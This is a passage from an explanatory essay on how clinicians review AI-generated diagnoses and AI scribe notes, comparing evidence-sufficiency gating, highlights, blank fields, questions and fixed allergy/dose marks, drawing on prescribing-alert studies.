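Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested a related way to choose which AI diagnoses clinicians review. Their software scores whether the evidence collected is sufficient for each diagnosis. It accepts the top-scoring half of cases without review only if local test cases give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right. If that test fails, the software applies the same test to diagnoses that agree across five runs. If that fails too, clinicians review every case.

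On 551 recorded acute cases, 98.9% of the automatically accepted diagnoses were right. On a collection of cases from many specialties, neither kind of automatic acceptance passed, so every case went to clinicians. These results are for diagnoses, not notes, and one of the four authors works for a device maker. But the same fallback would suit AI scribes: if a department can't show that its unflagged text is safe enough, its clinicians should review the whole note.

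### Alternatives to highlighting

A clinician can sign a note without looking at its highlights. Other designs require an answer:

| Design | What the clinician has to do | Most useful for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Decide whether to look | Text that the source contradicts | The clinician ignores it |
| Blank field | Supply the fact | Serious facts that the source leaves unclear | The field stays empty, or the clinician misremembers |
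| Question | Answer it | Facts that only the doctor or patient knows | An automatic "yes" |
| Fixed mark on allergies and doses | Confirm them in every note | Serious errors that software detects poorly | Confirmation becomes routine |

Evidence from prescribing suggests that requiring doctors to respond to an alert can make a large difference. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital. A reminder required no action, a warning required a revision or a written reason, and a mandatory alert blocked the prescription until the doctor changed it. The system stopped 0.99% of prescriptions with reminders, 54.2% of those with warnings and 96.91% of those with mandatory alerts.

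The mandatory figure mostly reflects the block, and the three levels may have covered different kinds of problem, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of design alone. A required response can also become a formality. When doctors gave a written reason, 97% of the prescriptions went through. Some of those reasons were presumably sound, but typing a reason doesn't show that the doctor reconsidered.

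Leaving a field blank in a clinical note means the clinician doesn't see a plausible wrong answer, but filling it in takes longer than glancing at a highlight, and much of that time is wasted if the draft would have been right. Under the decision rule, blanks therefore suit fields where an error is both likely and harmful, such as an allergy that the recording didn't capture clearly. A dose that is clear in the transcript should stay in the note, with its source beside it.

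The wording of a question also matters. "What did you find when you examined the chest?" takes longer to answer than "Did you examine the chest?", but it is harder to answer without thinking.

Always marking allergies and doses doesn't depend on a detector, so it can help clinicians catch a wrong dose that has a low doubt score. If the prompt appears even when the draft's allergy section is empty, it can also help them catch a missing allergy. Allergies and medication formed the largest group of findings in the Fox census, and these errors can do enough harm to justify a check even when the chance of error is small.

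A mark on every note looks the same whether or not something is wrong, so clinicians may ignore it, as clinicians in New York tended to ignore repeated reminders. A fixed prompt can also appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asks hospital staff to verify a patient's home medicines, but fires if physicians open the list before pharmacists have finished their part.

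Reducing repeat prompts may help. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests suppressing alerts about a painkiller that the patient has already tolerated. Similarly, an AI scribe could skip the prompt to review an allergy list that a clinician confirmed at the last visit, provided the patient mentioned nothing new. The scribe would need to detect new information reliably, or skipping the prompt would hide the omissions that the prompt is meant to catch.

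In the invented cough note, the doctor could see a question about the allergy, the transcript's words beside the paracetamol dose, and a question about the chest examination. Together these could reveal all three errors, but three prompts is a lot for five sentences. In a longer note with eight medicines, marking every dose would produce more prompts than many clinicians would read, so the hospital might mark only new or changed doses and doses of drugs for which a small mistake is dangerous.
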